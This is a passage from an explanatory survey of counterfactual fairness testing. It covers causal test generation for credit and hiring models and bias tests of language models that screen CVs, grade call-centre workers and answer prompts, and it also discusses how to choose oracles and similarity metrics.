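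Researchers have demonstrated all five steps, but not together. LIMI generates realistic records to start from, and CausalFT starts from existing ones. Alvarez and Ruggieri infer background factors for recorded complainants and propagate the change in the sensitive attribute. Karvanen and colleagues do the same for simulated credit applicants and run the models on the results, but they sample the applicants at random. Aequitas and ADF show that a guided search finds failures much faster than random sampling, but only for pairs that differ in the sensitive attribute alone. Ehyaei and colleagues come closest, since they recover background factors and use gradients around each counterfactual, but they produce a trained model rather than a set of failing pairs. None of these works runs the whole loop to generate tests, so they don't show how many more failures it would find than random sampling,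 or how much effort it would take.

Some parts should be easy to combine. For example, the generator can use background factors to reject implausible records. In the loan equations, a woman who earns 100 has average savings of 33. If a candidate record gives her no savings, her $U_2$ is −33. Since $U_2$ has a standard deviation of 3, that is 11 standard deviations below average, and the generator can discard the record. This check relies on the equations, which might be wrong for high earners.

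Categorical features are harder to search. A small change in the background factor for occupation usually has no effect, but past some point it changes the occupation from clerk to manager. Gradients don't reveal these jumps, so the generator would have to try the alternatives one by one. Uncertain counterfactuals add more computation, because the generator has to infer the background factors and run the model on many versions of every candidate.

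A search that stops as soon as the decisions differ returns a borderline pair, such as the one with scores of 88 and 108, which is weak evidence. The generator should keep searching until both scores are well clear of the cut-off. With a gap of 20 points, the strongest pair is a woman who scores 98 and a male version who scores 118. This pair is a better case to show the bank, and its decisions would still differ if each score were off by less than 10 points.

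The generator needs a rule for giving up, too. Tenforty uses a statistical test to decide how many changed versions of one starting record must pass in a row. To support the claim that at least a share $\theta$ of all such versions would pass, the number is

$$K \ge \left\lceil \frac{-\log_2 B}{\log_2 \theta} \right\rceil$$

where $B$ is the required strength of evidence, and 100 counts as very strong. For $\theta = 0.99$ this takes 459 passes, and for $\theta = 0.95$ it takes 90. The calculation treats the versions as random draws. If the generator steers towards the boundary, a run of passes is more reassuring than the formula suggests when the steering works, and less so when the search is stuck in one corner.

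The loop also takes the causal graph as given. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, search over graphs instead of people. Their tool starts from a discovered graph in which the directions of some arrows are undetermined. It generates a new dataset from each of two compatible graphs, trains a model on each dataset and compares the models' fairness. If the difference is below a threshold, it alters the more promising graph and continues. On Adult, dropping certain features raised one measure of group unfairness by 0.15 under a graph in which gender affects occupation. When they reversed that arrow, dropping features consistently lowered the measure, by up to 0.13.

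They use this to check general advice about building fair models, and they measure group fairness rather than testing individual pairs. A counterfactual generator could use the same idea as a final check. After finding a failing pair, it would search the causal graphs that experts would defend for one under which the pair passes. If it finds one, the tester knows which arrow in the graph the finding of unfairness depends on.

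## Testing language models with changed text

Unlike a table of loan applications, a CV or call transcript has no labelled field for a person's sex, so a tester must first work out which words reveal the sensitive attribute. A first name, a pronoun, a girls' school or a netball team can each suggest that an applicant is a woman, and a speaker's dialect can suggest ethnicity.

Deleting the name from a CV can leave other signs of the person's demographic group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) uses languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to signal demographic groups in anonymised CVs. One of its profiles for a Tamil woman lists the Tamil language, classical Indian dance and sewing traditional outfits.

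The same words often signal other things. Membership in a sailing club, for instance, may indicate wealth more than ethnicity. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, point out that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship, and that "Mrs." reveals marital status as well as sex. If a model's decision changes with the name, the model may be responding to class. Using many names helps, because the result then depends less on what any one name suggests. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender. But using more names won't remove the class signal if most of a group's names suggest the same class.

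Memberships and awards can also differ in prestige. In an example from *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), a Black woman chairs an initiative and has a "Rising Star" award, while a Black man is president of an association and has an "Emerging Leader" award. A model that gives more weight to being a president than to being a chair would rank the man higher even if his sex had no effect on the ranking.

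### One CV in three versions

Suppose a language model screens this invented CV for a job in project management:

> Laura Bennett has eight years' experience as a project manager. She went to Northfield Girls' School, plays netball and took a year of maternity leave in 2021.

A tester could turn Laura into a man in three ways:

| What changes | Resulting CV |
|---|---|
| Name | Daniel Bennett has eight years' experience as a project manager. She went to Northfield Girls' School, plays netball and took a year of maternity leave in 2021. |
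| Name and pronouns | Daniel Bennett has eight years' experience as a project manager. He went to Northfield Girls' School, plays netball and took a year of maternity leave in 2021. |
| Linked details too | Daniel Bennett has nine years' experience as a project manager. He went to Northfield Boys' School, plays football and took two weeks of paternity leave in 2021. |

Changing only the name tests whether the name affects the decision when every other word stays the same. Researchers ran the same test on employers by sending them résumés with randomly assigned names. Here, though, the name clashes with the rest of the CV. The model might treat "Daniel" as a mistake or infer that the applicant is transgender, and either could change its decision.

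Changing the pronouns as well tests whether the stated sex affects the decision when the applicant's history stays the same. This is the text equivalent of an attribute-only test, but it is weak for this CV because the girls' school and the maternity leave still suggest that the applicant is a woman. The model may pass only because it ignored the new name and pronouns.

The last version tests how the model would have treated this applicant if she had been a man, and it is the only version that changes a qualification. The tester assumes that, as a man, the applicant would have taken two weeks of leave instead of a year, and so would have about nine years' experience. That assumption needs evidence, as the salary equation did in the loan example. A tester who accepts experience as a fair basis for hiring can change it back to eight years, which makes the test path-specific.

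Some of the other edits are less reliable. Swapping a girls' school for a boys' school is fairly safe, but swapping netball for football relies on a group average, and making that swap in every CV would produce a set of stereotyped CVs. It would be safer to extract a list of features from the CV, compute the counterfactual list with a causal model, and write a CV from each list in the same style, since otherwise the test may compare a person's writing with a machine's.

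### From templates to automated rewriting

Early text tests avoided most of these problems by using very simple sentences. Chen and colleagues describe handcrafted templates such as "<person> goes to the school in our neighborhood", which testers fill with different names or phrases. In one early study, Kiritchenko and Mohammad used 11 templates to check whether software gave different emotion and sentiment scores when the person's gender or race changed.

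Real text usually refers to a person more than once, so later tools rewrote existing passages. MT-NLP finds the words that refer to people, replaces them using word analogies, and discards results that are not fluent. BiasFinder identifies which names and pronouns refer to the same person, replaces them with placeholders, and fills these with many alternatives. Tracking these references avoids mismatches such as calling Daniel "she".

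Chen and colleagues present automated rewriting as a way to produce inputs that fit the definition of counterfactual fairness, but keeping the references consistent produces only the second version of the CV. A program that links "she" to "Laura" cannot determine that shorter leave would have meant more experience. HInter, which replaces pairs of identity words, has the same limit.

### CAFFE

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in December 2025, organizes such tests more formally. Its tool, CAFFE, adapts the parts of a conventional software test case:

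- an identifier;
- the intent of the prompt, such as asking a question or requesting a recommendation;
- any conversation that comes before it;
- the test environment, including the model version and settings;
- the prompts themselves;
- the steps for running the test;
- the expected fairness level, which is the lowest acceptable similarity between two answers;
- the measured similarity, and a pass or fail.

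The tester supplies the intent, the earlier conversation, the environment and the expected level, and CAFFE generates the prompts. It starts from CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of 1,508 sentence pairs about stereotypes. For each pair, GPT-4o mini extracted a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand. GPT-4o mini then wrote pairs of prompts that fit the chosen intent and differ only in the group. CAFFE uses 12 pairs for each topic and intent because prompts beyond that added almost no new vocabulary.

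The experiments covered GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, all old models by now. CAFFE failed a pair if the similarity between the answers was below 0.9. In a sample of 10,858 pairs, 75 per cent failed for GPT-4o mini, 89 per cent for Mistral and 93 per cent for Llama 2. A second experiment used three tasks, with these failure rates:

| Model | Answering questions | Judging sentiment | Detecting toxicity |
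|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3% | 87.1% | 98.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.7% | 92.5% | 98.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 91.8% | 99.0% | 93.9% |

These rates depend heavily on how CAFFE measures similarity. It uses latent semantic analysis, which compares texts using patterns of words that occur together. When the researchers instead compared the answers using BERT, an older language model that represents text as numbers, at most about 6 per cent of GPT-4o mini's pairs failed in any category. They chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most failures. But nobody had independently judged which pairs of answers were unfair, so the extra failures could be real discrimination or false alarms. A useful baseline would be the similarity between two answers to the same prompt. If that were also often below 0.9, most of the failures would be weak evidence of unfairness.

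The comparison with METAL, an earlier test generator, has the same weakness. For Llama 2, CAFFE's failure rate for toxicity detection was about 60 percentage points higher than METAL's published rate. CAFFE therefore flags more pairs, but the comparison doesn't show whether it finds more discrimination.

CAFFE's variants do not follow causal links. It defines counterfactual fairness as producing the same output for inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute, which is the attribute-only criterion. Many of its prompts also don't describe an individual whose other features could change. For example, one pair asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men and of straight men. A causal model of one person's life would not help here, because the test examines how a language model talks about two groups.

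### Names, accents and coaching notes

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tests 18 language models that grade individual workers from transcripts of their calls. Each model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker greeted the customer, and writes coaching notes. The researchers used 3,000 real transcripts and 30 questions.

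They changed gender through the worker's name and pronouns. For ethnicity and religion, they tried two versions, one with only a new name and one that also added language cues, such as a few Spanish words or "Inshallah". Other tests changed the worker's politeness or formality, or put information such as past coaching notes before the transcript. Another language model checked whether the edits preserved the meaning of the call, and rejected 20 per cent of the ethnicity and religion edits.

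The table shows how often the yes-or-no answer changed, averaged over the 18 models:

| Change | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Gender (name and pronouns) | 6.78% |
| Ethnicity (name only) | 6.02% |
| Ethnicity (name and language cues) | 9.71% |
| Religion (name only) | 6.25% |
| Religion (name and language cues) | 9.24% |
| Politeness | 6.93% |
| Formality | 7.07% |
| Past coaching notes | 16.44% |

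The researchers also graded unchanged transcripts repeatedly to get a baseline, and the answers differed about 3.8 per cent of the time on average. The average flip rate across all the changes ranged from 5.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 13.0 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. The baselines varied more between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a flip rate of 10.6 per cent and a baseline of zero. DeepSeek-R1 had a similar flip rate, 10.9 per cent, but its baseline was 9.0 per cent, so most of its flips may be random variation.

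Changing the name, with or without the pronouns, flipped slightly fewer answers than changing politeness or formality, so the name flips may partly reflect sensitivity to any edit. The language cues had a clearer effect, which a test that changed only names would have missed. A tester could check whether ethnicity or religion caused this effect by adding neutral phrases of the same length to other transcripts and comparing the flip rates. Flip rates count changes in both directions, so they don't show which groups the models favoured.

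Among eight models, instructions to be fair lowered the flip rate by up to 4.2 percentage points, but raised it slightly for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues describe their test as checking consistency, not a formal causal property. A full counterfactual would also have to account for how the call itself might have changed. For example, customers might have been ruder to a worker with a different accent, and the worker might have answered differently.

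### Keeping the qualifications fixed

Keita and colleagues changed more of the text but still kept the qualifications the same. They wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions such as "people manager" or "technical lead". Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, then estimated a salary, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert.

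Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates in both roles, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. To find out which words caused the gap, the researchers took 300 résumés and swapped the name line (name, title and pronouns) separately from the descriptions. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimates in all eight combinations of model and role that they tested. A male name line clearly raised them in only four, where it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

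Much of the gap therefore came from words that might carry real professional information. An employer could reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, but a woman may be less likely than a man to be described as a technical lead for the same work.

When the researchers asked four models to identify the racial group in each version, the models recognized at least 98.5 per cent of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 8 per cent of the white ones. For the white versions, they usually answered that they could not tell. Comparing Black and white versions was therefore closer to comparing a stated race with an unstated one.

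Barach (2026) tested tabular models rather than language models in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, published in August 2026. He trained a logistic regression on the Adult income records and treated a predicted high income as a decision to advance a job candidate. He then reset each person's sex, race and age group to a "privileged" value, held education, weekly hours and type of employer fixed, and ran the model again.

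Giving everyone the privileged values changed 8.0 per cent of the decisions. Surprisingly, 7.1 per cent of all decisions went from acceptance to rejection, and only 0.9 per cent went from rejection to acceptance. Age may explain this. The audit treats people aged 40 or over as disadvantaged, but older people in these records tend to earn more, so making them younger can lower their scores.

Before correction, women advanced at 7.8 per cent of the men's rate. Reversing every decision the audit flagged raised this to 44.9 per cent, still far below the 80 per cent that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and working hours, which the audit held fixed but which correlate with the protected attributes. On the COMPAS court records, the audit changed 2.7 per cent of decisions.

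### When the answers should differ

All of these tests treat a changed answer as a possible failure, but some questions have different correct answers for different people. Suppose a 30-year-old asks a medical chatbot about sudden, severe pain in the lower abdomen. A good answer should mention a possible ectopic pregnancy if the patient is a woman and a possible twisted testicle if the patient is a man, both of which are emergencies. A test that requires identical answers would fail a chatbot that gets both cases right and pass one that tells both patients to rest and wait.

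A better oracle checks each answer against what that patient needs. Before the test, a doctor could list the points each answer must contain and mark those that must be the same in both. Here, the possible causes should differ, but the advice to get urgent care should not. The tester then compares how many required points each answer misses. If the chatbot covers all five points for the man but only three of five for the woman, it has served her worse.

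This is the same judgement as choosing the fair paths in a causal graph. The tester accepts the effect of sex on the possible diagnoses and rejects any effect on how seriously the chatbot treats the pain. Past coaching notes might reasonably influence the advice a contact-centre worker receives, but they should not affect whether the model marks the worker as having greeted the customer.

CAFFE leaves this judgement to the tester. Its developers acknowledge that some unfair answers may go undetected, and that different answers can both be appropriate. In their example about gay and straight men, a good answer about gay men might discuss prejudice that straight men do not face, so low similarity would not be surprising.

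### Why similar answers can give opposite advice

Similarity scores can also miss a serious failure, because a recommendation may depend on a single word. Suppose a model writes two 50-word assessments of Laura and Daniel, with no word repeated within either assessment. They are identical except that one says "reject" and the other says "invite". A simple similarity measure based on word counts gives

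$$\frac{49}{\sqrt{50}\sqrt{50}} = 0.98$$

This is well above CAFFE's threshold of 0.9, so the pair would pass. Latent semantic analysis is more sophisticated than counting words, but it can also give a high score when nearly all the words are the same. Conversely, two answers that both recommend an interview could fail if they use completely different words.

The tester should therefore extract the recommendation from each response and compare the recommendations directly. The contact-centre study does this by asking for yes-or-no answers. Keita and colleagues extract a single salary from each response, using the midpoint if the model gives a range and leaving the value blank if the response is ambiguous.

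The rest of the text can still matter, since a recruiter may read the model's explanation as well as its recommendation. In the résumé study, explanations for the female versions used more adjectives about warmth and fewer about assertiveness. However, the models were often repeating words that the researchers had put into the résumés. Keita and colleagues removed the same résumé words from both explanations in a pair, and the gap shrank sharply. Removing from each explanation only the words in its own résumé would have created a new bias. For example, "strong" appeared only in male résumés, so it would have been removed from the men's explanations but left in the women's.
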